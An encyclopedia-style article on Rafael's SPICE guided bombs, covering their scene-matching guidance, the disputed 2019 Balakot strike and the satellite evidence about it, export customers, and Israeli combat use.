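# Rafael's SPICE guided bombs and automatic target recognition

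## The SPICE weapons and how scene matching guides them

SPICE ("Smart, Precise Impact, Cost-Effective") is a family of guided air-to-ground weapons from Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, a state-owned Israeli arms company. The SPICE 2000 and SPICE 1000 are guidance kits with sensors, wings or fins, and a computer that let an unguided bomb glide and steer to a target. The smaller SPICE 250 is a complete weapon with its own warhead. None of the three has an engine in its standard form. A fighter aircraft releases the weapon tens of kilometres from the target, and near the end of the glide a camera in the nose films the ground ahead. The weapon's computer compares that live image with stored images of the target area, corrects the weapon's position and finds the aim point. This method, called scene matching, works without satellite signals.

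NTI's *Rafael Advanced Defense Systems*, a company profile from an American non-proliferation organisation, traces Rafael to the Science Corps, which the Israeli government set up in 1948 to do research and design for the armed forces. A reorganisation in 1958 gave it the name Rafael and some autonomy under the Ministry of Defence. SPICE grew out of the Popeye, an air-launched missile with a television camera in its nose, which Rafael started work on in the early 1980s. The Popeye is known in the United States as the AGM-142.

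SPICE was publicly unveiled in 1999, according to *מזהות את המטרה, מתקנות מסלול ופוגעות* (2026), a Hebrew survey of the family by the Israeli news site ynet. A short notice in Flight International described the new kit as the "poor man's Popeye", meant for aircraft that could not carry the Popeye missile and for air forces with limited budgets. The kit had a television seeker, satellite navigation and a radio datalink that let the aircrew control the bomb in the last phase of its flight. Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, reported that the seeker and datalink came from the Popeye, and that Israel expected the weapon to cost a fifth as much as earlier versions of the AGM-142.

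Neither of those early notices mentions image matching, but it is prominent in a later report by the journalist Arie Egozi, written when the Israeli air force was about to equip its first squadron of F-16 fighters with the kit. By then the bomb needed no one to steer it after release, so a crew could drop several and turn away instead of guiding each one by hand until impact. Lockheed Martin (2019), announcing an agreement to sell the kits in the United States, stated that SPICE had been in use since 2003. ynet puts the start of production for the Israeli air force in the same year.

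### The three variants

The SPICE 2000, the variant at issue in the Indian strike at Balakot in February 2019, came first and fits 2,000-pound bombs. Rafael then introduced the SPICE 1000 at a Paris air show, where Flight Daily News reported that its lower weight would suit more types of aircraft and its fold-out wing would increase its range. The SPICE 250 followed at the 2013 Paris show. According to AIN's *Rafael Unveils New Spice Rack* (2013), an F-16 can carry 16 of them and an F-15 as many as 28. The launch aircraft can send each one new target information in flight, watch its approach, or call off the attack.

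Published accuracy figures for such weapons use the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons are expected to land. With a CEP of 3 metres, half are expected to miss by more than 3 metres, but about 94 per cent should land within 6 metres if the misses follow the usual bell curve. Rafael's brochure for the two kits, *SPICE* (2019), gives a CEP of less than 3 metres. Hughes's *Rafael enhances SPICE 250 with advanced automatic target recognition capability* gives "better than 3m" for the SPICE 250. Neither of these later sources gives the half-metre figure that Cole relayed in 2000.

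Sources agree less on range, especially for the SPICE 1000. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed Adds Some Israeli SPICE To Kinetics Market* (2019) gives 62 miles, or 100 kilometres. Greenberg's *Israel's SPICE 1000 bombs can soon drop from F-35 fighters* (2026) gives 75 miles, about 120 kilometres. The Jerusalem Post's *Rafael, Lockheed accelerate SPICE 1000 integration on Israeli F‑35s* and OSMP's *SPICE 1000*, an entry in an online catalogue of munitions photographed in war zones, both give 125 kilometres.

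| | SPICE 2000 | SPICE 1000 | SPICE 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Guidance kit | Guidance kit | Complete weapon |
| Weight | 2,000 lb (907 kg) class | 1,000 lb (453 kg) class | 250 lb (113 kg) |
| Warhead | Mk 84 or similar bomb, including penetrating types | Mk 83 or similar bomb, including penetrating types | 75 kg class, general-purpose or penetrating |
| Published range | Over 60 km in *SPICE*; about 60 km in The Jerusalem Post | 100 km in Breaking Defense; about 120 km in Greenberg; 125 km in The Jerusalem Post and OSMP | 100 km in Hughes |
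| Published accuracy (CEP) | Under 3 m in *SPICE* | Under 3 m in *SPICE* | Better than 3 m in Hughes |

A gliding bomb travels farther when released from higher up, so a range figure means little without the release height. AIN gives the SPICE 250 a range of 100 kilometres when dropped from around 40,000 feet. None of the four sources on the SPICE 1000 gives a release height, so it is hard to tell whether the weapon has improved since 2019 or whether Rafael now assumes a higher or faster release. The accuracy figures also seem to come from the manufacturer, and are given without test data.

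In February 2021, Rafael announced the SPICE 250 ER, a powered version of the smallest weapon that has a miniature jet engine and a range of at least 150 kilometres (Janes, 2021).

### How the weapon knows where it is

For most of its flight, a SPICE weapon relies on two navigation methods that many guided weapons use. The first is inertial navigation (INS). Instruments inside the weapon measure its accelerations and turns, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point to work out the current position, much as someone walking with closed eyes might count steps and turns. INS needs no outside signal, so it can't be jammed. But small measurement errors also add up, so the calculated position drifts further from the true one during the flight.

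Satellite navigation, such as the American GPS, does not drift in this way, because the receiver calculates its position afresh each time by timing radio signals from several satellites. In the SPICE 250, according to Breaking Defense, the GPS receiver is a backup to the inertial system and reduces its drift. However, GPS signals are very faint when they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can drown them out.

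The third source of information is the electro-optical seeker, the camera in the nose, which sets SPICE apart from simpler guided bombs. Defense Update's *Rafael's SPICE Guided Weapon* describes a dual seeker with a daylight camera and an infrared camera, which detects differences in heat and so can work at night.

### One attack, from planning to impact

To attack a fixed building, planners first prepare what Rafael calls a mission, which includes the target's coordinates, images of the area and terrain data. They choose the compass direction and angle at which the bomb is to arrive. A steep dive suits a target that the bomb has to penetrate. According to the *SPICE* brochure, one weapon can hold 100 missions, and crews can plan them on the ground or in the air. The pilot assigns one mission to each weapon before release.

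At release, the aircraft passes its position to the weapon, according to AIN's description of the SPICE 250. This gives the inertial system its starting point. The weapon then glides towards the target area using inertial and satellite navigation, while the aircraft is meant to stay out of range of the air defences around the target.

As the weapon gets close, the seeker takes over. The computer compares the live image with the reference data in its memory and adjusts the flight path. Once the match succeeds, the weapon has its aim point and flies to it at the planned angle. Rafael calls this process automatic target acquisition (ATA), and Hughes reports that all three variants have it. ATA finds a particular fixed target that people chose beforehand. It is separate from the recognition of target types, which Rafael added to the SPICE 250 in 2019.

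Rafael has published this sequence but not the algorithm that compares the images. Its brochure calls the scene-matching technology "unique" and robust to scenery changes, countermeasures and navigation errors. The general idea is older than SPICE, and the American Tomahawk cruise missile has used a form of it since the 1980s. The principles of image matching are well known in computer vision, though Rafael's version may differ in any of the details.

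Scene matching is like laying a stored picture, printed on transparent film, over the live one and sliding it around to find where the roads, roofs and field edges line up best. A computer scores how well the two pictures agree at each trial position and looks for the highest score.

The distance by which the film had to move is the useful part. Suppose the inertial system has calculated a position from which a certain crossroads should appear in the middle of the picture. The best match puts the crossroads to the left of the middle, by an amount that corresponds to 40 metres on the ground. If the camera is pointing where the computer takes it to be pointing, the weapon must be 40 metres to the right of its calculated position, because the crossroads has not moved. The computer subtracts the 40 metres and steers from the corrected position. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

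Real pictures are harder to match. A satellite or reconnaissance aircraft will usually have taken the stored image from another height and direction, so the software has to allow for the change of viewpoint. The terrain data in each mission probably helps with this. A night-time infrared image also has different light and dark areas from a daytime photograph of the same street, which is why many matching methods compare outlines instead of brightness. A computer will always find a best match, even between two unrelated pictures, so it also needs to test whether that match is good enough. The brochure implies that SPICE has such a test, since the weapon acquires its target only after "successful completion" of the matching.

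### What the pictures correct, and what they require

Scene matching removes two errors. One is the weapon's error about its own position, which grows when jamming leaves the inertial system to drift alone. The camera needs no outside signal, so it can still correct this error. Oron Oriol, then Rafael's head of marketing, said in AIN's *Rafael Demonstrates The Pixel Revolution* (2015) that handing coordinates from a sensor to a weapon can work, "but not if your GPS is being jammed". The inertial system still has to bring the weapon close enough for the camera to see the right piece of ground. The wide-angle seeker that Egozi describes presumably makes this easier.

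The other is target location error, a mistake in the coordinates of the target itself. If a list places a building 20 metres from its true position, a bomb that steers only by coordinates will fly accurately to the wrong spot. Scene matching ties the aim point to the picture, where the roof is in the right place relative to the streets around it. An air force source told Egozi that target location error was therefore "not an issue". That seems right for small errors in coordinates. But scene matching can't correct for a planner who picks the wrong building, because the weapon would match the scene correctly and hit that building.

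Scene matching requires someone to obtain an image of the target area before the attack, recent enough that the place still looks much the same, and combine it with terrain data and coordinates. This is routine for buildings and bases that an air force has watched for years, and Egozi's source spoke of loading dozens of potential targets before a flight. It is harder for a target that turns up during the fighting. In 2015, Rafael addressed this problem by shortening the process of getting from an image to an assigned weapon. At its Paris stand, visitors could pick out a target on a touchscreen that showed images from a reconnaissance pod, then assign a missile or a SPICE bomb to it.

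### When the camera cannot see the target

Thick cloud or smoke can hide the scene from both daylight and infrared cameras. SPICE then relies on coordinates, and a source told Egozi that its accuracy is like that of the JDAM, an American kit that guides bombs by satellite and inertial navigation. The weapon can still land close to the target, but any error in the listed coordinates carries through to the point of impact, as does any drift that satellite signals have not corrected. The worst case is cloud combined with jamming, which leaves only inertial navigation for the last stretch. Rafael claims "adverse weather" operation, and the weapon does still work in bad weather, but there is no reason to expect the 3-metre figure when the seeker cannot view the scene.

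The brochure lists a 95 per cent probability of target acquisition, which leaves about one weapon in twenty without a match. Those failures would barely affect the CEP, the distance within which half the weapons land, because it stays almost the same whether the worst twentieth miss by 10 metres or by 200. For people living near a target, a rare wide miss may matter more than the typical small one, and Rafael has published no figure for wide misses.

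Defense Update describes a manual mode in which an operator watches the seeker's picture over a datalink and finds the target when the weapon has failed to do so in poor weather. The SPICE 250 has a two-way datalink as standard. Rafael's brochure for the larger kits lists none, so the option may depend on what the customer has bought. Manual control is most useful in haze or broken cloud, where an operator may still make out a building that the software could not match. Under solid cloud the operator cannot see the target either, and the weapon must rely on its coordinates alone.

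## The Balakot strike of February 2019

On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police near Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed (JeM), an armed group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. Before dawn on 26 February, Indian aircraft bombed what India described as a JeM training camp, at a religious school on a hilltop south of the Pakistani town of Balakot. It was India's first air strike across the border since the 1971 war, according to *India-Pakistan Standoff* (Sevea, 2019).

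India and Pakistan agree that Indian bombs landed in the area but disagree about whether any hit a building. Most of the independent evidence suggests that they missed by 100 metres or more. A miss that large is very hard to explain for a weapon with a published CEP of 3 metres, unless something went wrong before release or the camera failed to correct the aim.

### The Indian and Pakistani accounts

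India's foreign secretary announced that the strike had killed "a very large number" of JeM members but gave no figure. Details came later, mostly from unnamed officers. In ThePrint's *New Balakot images show 3 clear IAF Spice 2000 bomb holes*, Sameer Joshi, a former Mirage 2000 pilot, relayed the air force's account that Mirage 2000s released five SPICE 2000s, which all fell within 2 metres of their aim points, and brought a sixth home. Officers gave slightly different numbers in NDTV's *What Unreleased Satellite Images Of The Balakot Strikes Show*. They said three bombs hit a hostel for trainees, 1.5 to 3 metres from their aim points, and two more hit a guest house and the trainers' quarters with no error.

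The sixth bomb stayed on its aircraft because of a navigation fault, according to Kashmir Despatch's *Five of six designated targets were hit in Balakot airstrike*, a repost of an Indian Express report on the air force's internal review. The inertial system of the 35-year-old Mirage had drifted, so the aircraft's position did not match the bomb's. A SPICE weapon takes its starting position from the aircraft, so the explanation is believable.

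The air force said that it had proof from synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes and can see through cloud. It gave the government radar and satellite pictures in early March, according to Firstpost. India did not publish them. NDTV's *Why Air Force Has Not Shown Video Proof Of Balakot Strike* (2019) attributed this to confidentiality clauses with the friendly country that had supplied the satellite pictures. A few journalists saw one print, which showed a sloping hostel roof with three holes, each a metre across. In NDTV's *Happy We Tackled Ghost Of Balakot* (2025), the head of the air force, Amar Preet Singh, said that no images of the damage had been available and that "we could not convince our own people". This seems to conflict with the earlier claim of proof, though he may have meant images fit for release.

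India had planned to film the attack. The Mirages also carried six Crystal Maze missiles, a version of the Popeye, the missile from which SPICE descends. These would have sent back live video as the aircrew steered them to the target. Low cloud prevented their launch, and the SPICE bombs had no video link to the aircraft.

Pakistan's military spokesman, Asif Ghafoor, said that Pakistani fighters had forced the Indian aircraft to dump their bombs on empty ground. He posted photographs of craters among trees that same morning and denied any damage or casualties. He invited diplomats and observers to the site, but Pakistani officials then kept reporters away. A Reuters team was turning back from the hill for the third time when The Wire carried its report. Reporters and diplomats visited on 10 April, 43 days after the strike. They had less than half an hour there, mostly in the school's main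 building, according to Gulf Times' *Media diplomats taken to Indian air strike site*. By then, Indian air force sources had told Joshi that the main hall was never a target, so the visit could not settle much about the strike's damage.

### What investigators found on the hillside

The first independent evidence came from *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* by DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Its researchers compared Ghafoor's photographs and a local video with satellite images. Tree clusters and a group of buildings on the ridge matched, which put the craters on a wooded slope close to the school. One photograph showed tail fins very like those of a SPICE 2000. The researchers also compared Planet Labs satellite images from 25 and 27 February and found fresh damage in the woods but none to the buildings. They put the craters about 100 metres from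 the nearest structures.

Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) looked for missing vegetation instead. Healthy leaves reflect infrared light strongly, so damaged trees stand out in an infrared image. In an analysis republished by The Wire, he identified three impact areas 150 to 200 metres from the edge of the facility. This is farther than DFRLab's estimate, perhaps because the two measured from different points. Both distances are far outside the weapon's published accuracy.

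Indian officials told NDTV that militants might have made the craters while training with home-made explosives, according to The Quint's *Satellite Images vs Bunker Buster Ammo* (2019). Vinayak Bhat, a retired Indian colonel who analyses satellite images, suggested in ThePrint that Pakistani soldiers could have hurriedly dug and burned the marks. The timing and witness accounts count against both explanations. The damage appeared between 25 and 27 February, Ghafoor posted his photographs within hours of the strike, and villagers told Reuters of huge explosions and of bombs landing among the trees. It is unclear what struck the hillside that night if all five bombs hit buildings.

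A Planet Labs satellite image from 4 March gave a closer view of the roofs, showing details as small as 72 centimetres, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2019). At least six buildings were still standing, and Reuters saw no holes, scorching or blown-out walls. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in satellite imagery, said he would have expected visible damage from the bombs India was reported to have used.

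A sharper image, with 50-centimetre resolution, was taken on 27 February, a day after the strike. European Space Imaging's *Satellite Imagery confirms India missed target in Pakistan airstrike* (2019) reported no scorching and "no large distinguishable holes" in the roofs. The image is probably the most useful of those published, because there was so little time for repairs before it was taken.

The defence publisher Jane's also concluded that no weapon had struck a structure. The Citizen's *Jane’s Defence Weekly Says Targets Not Hit by Indian Military* reports that Jane's analysts saw one possible crater in open ground inside the site. With Ruser's three, that would account for at most four of the five bombs, and the location of the rest is unknown.

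### Could the bombs have left only small holes?

India's supporters reply that the weapon was a penetrator, a bomb with a thick steel case and a small explosive charge. They say it would punch through a roof, explode inside after a delay and kill the occupants without bringing the building down. Joshi puts the entry holes at 50 to 80 centimetres wide and the charge at 70 to 80 kilograms of TNT, compared with 428 kilograms of explosive in an ordinary Mk 84 bomb.

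Holes of that size would be hard to see, since each would be one or two pixels across in the 50-centimetre image and about one in the Planet Labs image. A roof that looks intact from orbit might therefore have a hole in it, so the Reuters finding of "no discernible holes" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Blast damage is harder to hide. In The Strategist's *India’s strike on Balakot*, Ruser and his ASPI colleagues Marcus Hellyer and Aakriti Bachhawat answered that even a bomb with a reduced charge would cause damage that satellites could identify. They gave no calculation, but Joshi's article contains most of what one needs. He estimates the pressure from an explosion in an enclosed space with this formula:

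pressure in kilopascals = 2410 × (kilograms of explosive ÷ cubic metres of space)^0.72

He describes the trainees' building as 12 by 10 by 8 metres, or 960 cubic metres. In that space, one 80-kilogram charge would produce about 400 kilopascals, nearly thirty times the 14 kilopascals he considers enough to collapse a non-concrete building. Windows and a thin metal roof would release some of that pressure, but only by blowing out. Officers told NDTV that three bombs hit the hostel.

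Joshi avoids this result by assuming that the bomb buried itself 3.5 metres deep in rock before it exploded, which would muffle the blast. Joshi bases that depth on an assumed penetration of concrete, not on anything found at the site. The depth also fits poorly with the plan that sources described to NDTV, in which the SPICE bombs were to target people on the ground and first floors.

The claimed entry marks are also doubtful. Bhat pointed to four dark spots on the roof of the largest building. Jane's found that a mark the Indian media had presented as a possible entry point was already there in August 2018, and air force sources later said they had not aimed at that building. Joshi then identified other marks on the hostel roof in the European Space Imaging picture.

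Herald pointed out that Indian officials also changed their account of the roofs. They first told reporters that the Pakistani army had replaced the roofs within two days, and later said that holes were still visible. The first version conflicts with the image from 27 February, which shows roofs in place after one day. Bhat (2025) writes in *Op Sindoor* that the repairs were finished by 10 a.m. on the day of the strike. That timing is compatible with the image, but metal sheeting laid over a few holes would not conceal the effects of several explosions indoors.

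None of the images can show whether anyone died. Reuters found no evidence of deaths in its interviews around the site, whereas Joshi cites unnamed witnesses who said they saw at least 35 bodies. No independent investigator has confirmed that figure.

### A shared error in height

NewsClick's *Balakot Air Strike Missed Its Intended Targets, Suggests New Satellite Imagery* dates the ASPI article to 27 March 2019. Its three authors also suggested why such an accurate weapon might miss. They noticed that all three bombs had missed by similar distances and in almost the same direction. Random faults would have scattered the bombs around their targets, so this pattern suggests that they flew accurately to points that were all wrong in the same way.

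Their main candidate explanation is a confusion between two ways of measuring height. Satellite navigation calculates height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical approximation of the Earth's shape. Maps usually give height above mean sea level, which follows the Earth's uneven gravity. In north-eastern Pakistan the two differ by around 33 metres, though ASPI warns that the figure at Balakot may be higher or lower.

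A roof mapped at a hypothetical 1,200 metres above sea level would be about 1,167 metres above the ellipsoid. If a planner enters 1,200 and the bomb's computer treats it as height above the ellipsoid, the bomb will aim for a point 33 metres above the roof. It will fly through that point and continue down to the ground.

How far it carries on depends on its dive and on the terrain. Over each metre of forward travel, the bomb drops by the tangent of its dive angle, while ground that slopes away drops by the tangent of the slope. The bomb therefore closes on the ground by the difference between the two, and it has to make up the whole height error before it hits:

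miss = height error ÷ (tan dive angle − tan downhill slope)

The table applies this to a 33-metre error. The figures are illustrative, since the dive angles and slopes are assumptions.

| Downhill slope beyond the target | Miss at a 45-degree dive | Miss at a 70-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Level ground | 33 m | 12 m |
| 25 degrees | about 62 m | about 14 m |
| 35 degrees | about 110 m | about 16 m |

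On a steep hillside, a 33-metre error can produce a miss as large as DFRLab estimated. Ruser's figure of 150 metres would require a slope of about 38 degrees at the same 45-degree dive, or a shallower dive. ASPI attributes the differences between the three misses to the uneven terrain. When it drew the flight paths in three dimensions, they were parallel and pointed back towards the area where India said it had released the bombs.

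The explanation depends heavily on the dive angle. Joshi believes the bombs came down almost vertically, in which case a height error of this size would have moved them only a few metres. However, he inferred the angle from the disputed roof marks. He also thought the Mirages had crossed into Pakistani-held territory to make a steep dive possible, but according to the air force review, they released the bombs from the Indian side. A bomb that has glided close to its maximum range has less height left for a steep final dive.

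Defence Journal (2019), a Pakistani magazine, accepted the ASPI explanation but got the direction of the error wrong. It suggested that the height entered was too low, but that would make a bomb hit the slope short of the target rather than overshoot it.

ASPI warned that a height error "may not be the actual explanation". India combined French aircraft, Israeli bombs, American satellite navigation and possibly maps drawn to an older Indian reference system, so a mistake in converting coordinates could have occurred elsewhere. Some rival explanations are weaker. Ghafoor's claim that the pilots dumped their bombs is hard to believe, because bombs released in panic tens of kilometres away would not all land within about 200 metres of the camp. An article in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, raised the possibility that the pilots had released the bombs from too far away, but bombs released too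 far away should have fallen short, whereas ASPI's reconstruction has them passing over the ridge.

Ruser had earlier raised the possibility that India missed on purpose, to show that it could strike Pakistan without starting a wider war. A deliberate offset would produce the same parallel misses, so the satellite images cannot rule it out. The Crystal Maze plan makes it less likely, because an air force that meant to miss would have had little reason to bring six missiles to film the impacts.

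### Did the bombs use their cameras?

A wrong height should not matter much to a SPICE bomb whose scene matching has worked, so analysts at ASPI inferred that the bombs flew on coordinates alone. They thought the Indian air force had probably chosen this simpler method because image guidance would have required detailed models of the site and considerable reconnaissance beforehand.

That inference is unconfirmed, and one early report counts against part of it. Defence sources cited in ThePrint's *IAF’s Balakot strike lasted 21 mins, used 1,000 kg Israeli bombs* said the bombs carried both coordinates and an image of the camp. If they were right, the air force did prepare for scene matching.

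Cloud could reconcile the two accounts. The low cloud that prevented the launch of the Crystal Maze missiles may also have hidden the school from the SPICE seekers, leaving the bombs to steer by coordinates alone. Defence Journal also blames the weather and describes complete cloud cover and heavy rain over several days. It adds that aircrew would have had to steer the bombs by datalink until impact, which is true of the Crystal Maze but not of SPICE. Nobody has published the height of the cloud base, and if the bombs came out of the cloud high enough above the ridge, their cameras might have had time to find a match.

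Planners had chosen the buildings in advance, and software that recognises types of target played no reported part in the strike. Rafael offers that software on the SPICE 250. Bhat and others at first guessed that India had used this smaller weapon, but air force sources have said it was the SPICE 2000.

### Later accounts

Neither government has changed its position. FORCE's *The Jury is Still Out* records that in 2020 the Indian air chief, R.K.S. Bhadauria, said there was "absolutely no doubt" about the hit, and that his predecessor, B.S. Dhanoa, again spoke of conclusive proof. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, quotes the retired Pakistani general Khalid Kidwai, who called the attack a "single unsuccessful airstrike" the same year. Some Indian journalists have also rejected their government's account. The Caravan's *The Balakot Misdirection* (2025) states that the air force missed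 its targets.

In May 2025, after another militant attack, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. This time it released video and satellite images, which an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats as a lesson learned from Balakot.

Bhat's best argument about 2019 also comes from those strikes. He believes that India may have used similar weapons at Muridke, the headquarters of another armed group, Lashkar-e-Taiba. The entry points there were less than a metre wide, and even a trained eye could find only subtle signs of damage to one collapsed building. Damage can therefore be harder to see in satellite images than a layperson would expect. But photographs from the ground confirmed the hits at Muridke, while the published ground photographs from Balakot show craters in a wood. No independent observer is known to have examined the Balakot hostel until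 the Pakistani army had controlled the site for six weeks.

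## Sales abroad and use in war

India ordered more SPICE bombs less than four months after the Balakot strike. India and Greece are the only foreign customers whose purchases are well documented. Rafael told The Jerusalem Post that it has sold the SPICE 1000 to "several countries" and that a number of air forces use it, but did not name them.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes totals that cover Israeli weapons of every kind, so they don't show who bought SPICE. India took about 34 per cent of Israel's arms exports between 2020 and 2024, according to SIPRI figures in Globes' *India to procure 1,000 Rafael SPICE air-to-surface missiles*. The Times of Israel's *Israel has surpassed UK as 7th-largest global arms exporter, report shows* reports that SIPRI counts South Korea and Singapore among the other significant buyers.

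| Country | Weapon | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | SPICE 2000 | 2019 | Contract; first batch delivered |
| Unnamed Asian country, probably India | SPICE 2000, with other equipment | 2020 | Contract |
| India | SPICE 1000 | December 2025 | Government approval, no known contract |
| Greece | SPICE 1000 and 2000 | 2022 | Contract; first deliveries reported in November 2026 |
| Brazil | SPICE kits for Gripen fighters | By 2019 | Selection reported in the press |
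| Colombia, Singapore, South Korea | Not specified | Not specified | Named in lists of users, no known contract |
| United States, Poland | SPICE 250; also the SPICE 1000 and 2000 in the United States | 2019 and 2021 | Marketing agreements, no known order |

### India

Reports differ on the size and price of the 2019 order. Defense Mirror's *Israel Completes Delivery of First Batch of Spice-2000 Bombs to India* (2019) gives 100 bombs for 3 billion rupees ($43.2 million), or $432,000 each. Israel Hayom's *Indian Air Force to buy SPICE bombs from Israeli defense contractor Rafael* (2019), citing Indian media, gives about 200 for about $30 million, or roughly $150,000 each. The first price may include Mk 84 warheads, but an unguided Mk 84 costs far less than the difference between the two unit prices.

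Indian air force sources said in September 2019 that the first batch had arrived. Defense Mirror reported that the new bombs would carry warheads that could destroy buildings completely. The air force said the penetrating bombs used at Balakot had left only small holes in the roofs. Satellite images would show damage from the new bombs much more clearly, whether or not the dispute over the damage at Balakot influenced the order.

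In December 2020, Rafael announced a $200 million contract with an Asian country it did not name. The deal covered SPICE 2000s, Spike anti-tank missiles and communication systems, without a separate price for each. Defense Mirror's *Israel’s Rafael Wins $200M Asian Deal for SPICE-2000 Bombs, Spike ATGMs* (2020) reports that Jane's identified the buyer as India, citing official British sources.

Kalyani Rafael Advanced Systems, a joint venture between Rafael and an Indian industrial group, makes SPICE equipment in Hyderabad, India. The Times of India reported in March 2021 that the Balakot bombs had been made there. It is unclear how much of each kit the plant produces. Lockheed Martin said in 2019 that factories in eight American states made over 60 per cent of SPICE, so Hyderabad's share was probably limited at that time.

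The latest Indian purchase is still at an early stage. On 29 December 2025, the Defence Acquisition Council, chaired by the defence minister, granted "acceptance of necessity" for a list of equipment. The air force's part included SPICE 1000 kits, according to Lokmat Times' *Defence Acquisition Council approves Rs 79,000 crore proposals to enhance capabilities*. With this approval, the government accepts the need for the equipment and lets the purchase proceed, but the ministry may still change the quantity or drop it before signing a contract.

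The $8.7 billion that some reports give as the cost of the SPICE kits is roughly the value of the entire list of proposals. News On AIR's *Centre clears Rs 79,000 crore defence proposals to enhance capabilities* (2025), from India's state broadcaster, gives a total of 790 billion rupees for proposals from the army, navy and air force, which also included loitering munitions, radars, guided rockets and air-to-air missiles. If 1,000 kits cost $8.7 billion, each would cost $8.7 million, about twenty times the higher of the two reported prices from 2019.

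The number of kits is also unconfirmed. A week before the council met, the Indian news outlet Times Now expected it to consider just over 300. Globes reported 1,000. Elmas's *India to procure 1,000 SPICE air-to-surface missiles from Israel's Rafael*, in The Jerusalem Post, gives the same figure, but it is a reprint of the Globes article. The ministry's list, as Lokmat Times reported it, includes the kits but gives no quantity.

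India may have used SPICE again in its strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. The main evidence is Bhat's interpretation of the small entry holes at Muridke, but other penetrating weapons could leave similar holes. Identifiable fragments or an official statement naming the weapon would be much stronger evidence.

### Greece and the less certain customers

Greece signed an agreement in 2022 for the SPICE 1000 and 2000, along with Rampage, an Israeli supersonic air-to-ground missile. Globes' *Greece receives shipment of Israeli munitions* (2026) reports that senior officials confirmed to Greek media in November 2026 that Greece had received the first shipment. It also cites a Greek press report that air force officers are interested in the SPICE 250, but mentions no order.

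The Greek air force still has to certify the weapons on its F-16s. In *Rampage και SPICE στα ελληνικά F-16*, a report for the Greek defence site OnAlert, Σαρικάς (2026) expects the first tests soon. They will check that the aircraft can safely carry and release the weapons, and that the weapons work with its onboard systems. The upgraded F-16 Vipers have priority, followed by the older Block 50 and Block 30 aircraft. OSMP already lists the SPICE 1000 as in service with the Greek air force, which seems premature.

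The evidence for Brazil is weaker. Defense Update wrote in 2019 that SPICE had been selected for the country's new Gripen fighters. A Brazilian defence site later reported that Brazil had bought 70 Israeli missiles and bombs for the Gripen, but that total covers more than one kind of weapon, so it is unclear how many SPICE kits were included, if any.

Colombia, Singapore and South Korea appear in online lists of SPICE users, but the lists give no contract, quantity or delivery date. Singapore and South Korea buy many Israeli weapons, so they could plausibly have bought SPICE. The evidence for Colombia is weaker.

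### The American connection

In 2019, Lockheed Martin and Rafael agreed to develop, market and manufacture the SPICE 1000 and 2000 for sale in the United States. In 2021, Lockheed Martin announced another agreement to offer the SPICE 250 to the United States and Poland. Neither agreement included an order.

The American government has also approved large transfers of SPICE equipment to Israel. CNN's *US plans to transfer $320 million in precision bomb equipment to Israel* (2023) reported a planned transfer of "Spice Family Gliding Bomb Assemblies". The relevant congressional committees had approved it earlier that year, before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. The State Department formally notified congressional leaders on 31 October, while Israel was bombing Gaza. The Canadian outlet Western Standard mentions a 2020 order for the same equipment, worth more than $400 million.

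Israel imports SPICE assemblies from the United States because Rafael's American subsidiary, Rafael USA, produces them and sells them to its parent company. The assemblies need American approval before they can leave the country, which gives the US government some control over part of Israel's supply. The published values do not show how many complete kits Israel received.

### Fitting the SPICE 1000 to the F-35

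In September 2026, Rafael announced that it and Lockheed Martin were integrating the SPICE 1000 with the F-35I, Israel's version of the American stealth fighter. The work is taking place at Lockheed Martin's facilities in the United States. Greenberg reports that Rafael expects to finish development and testing "within a few months", after which Israel can clear the weapon for operational use. Rafael says that other F-35 operators will be able to field it later.

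The plan is much older than the announcement. In 2019, Defense Update reported that SPICE would equip Israel's F-35s and then become available to other operators. D'Urso (2026), in *Rafael is Integrating SPICE 1000 on the Israeli F-35I Adir*, cites an American acquisition report, dated 21 April 2026 and cleared for publication in August, that describes a strategy to speed up the integration of the SPICE 1000B through a process called "SPICE Lite". Published accounts do not explain what this process leaves out or postpones.

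Bombs hanging under the wings reflect radar, so a stealth aircraft has to carry its weapons internally to stay hard to detect. According to The Jerusalem Post, the SPICE 1000 will fit in the internal bay of F-35s with the newer TR-3 computers. Israel received three of these aircraft in January 2026, out of a fleet of about fifty. If only the TR-3 aircraft can carry the bomb internally, the first operational clearance may apply to only a small part of the fleet.

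No other F-35 operator is known to have ordered the weapon. Integrating it for Israel would spare a later buyer much of the technical work, but that buyer would still need a contract, export approvals and clearance for its own aircraft.

### Israel's use in war

Israel has used SPICE in at least five places. The evidence varies in strength and in how specifically it identifies the weapon used.

| Place | Variants reported | Basis for the identification |
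|---|---|---|
| Gaza | SPICE 1000 | Munition images catalogued by OSMP |
| Lebanon | SPICE 1000 and 2000 | OSMP; press photographs of a falling bomb |
| Syria | SPICE 1000 and 250 | OSMP; a report by Egozi |
| Yemen | SPICE 1000; other variants possible | OSMP; The Jerusalem Post |
| Iran | SPICE 1000 and 250 | The Jerusalem Post; Israeli air force videos; a statement by Rafael on the SPICE 1000 |

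OSMP's analysts identify weapons from photographs of them or their remains, comparing features such as fin shape, markings, colour and weight class with known models. A guidance kit can leave recognisable metal parts after the bomb explodes. The catalogue labels its identifications "tentative", which is sensible for damaged fragments. Its SPICE 1000 entry describes "widespread use" in Gaza, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen, but does not include the number of bombs Israel dropped in each.

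The clearest single case is from Lebanon, where the photojournalist Bilal Hussein photographed a bomb in October 2024 an instant before it hit a building in a Beirut suburb. The Associated Press reported that it appeared to be a SPICE 2000. Israel said the building housed Hezbollah facilities. An intact bomb in flight is much easier to identify than fragments in rubble, and the photographs clearly show which building it hit.

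The report from Syria is harder to check. Egozi wrote that SPICE 250s had hit moving Iranian targets, including a mobile command unit for armed drones. Minutes earlier, a drone had tried to enter Israeli airspace and been shot down. His undated report gives no location or images. A hit on a moving vehicle also does not prove that recognition software found it, because an operator can redirect the SPICE 250 in flight.

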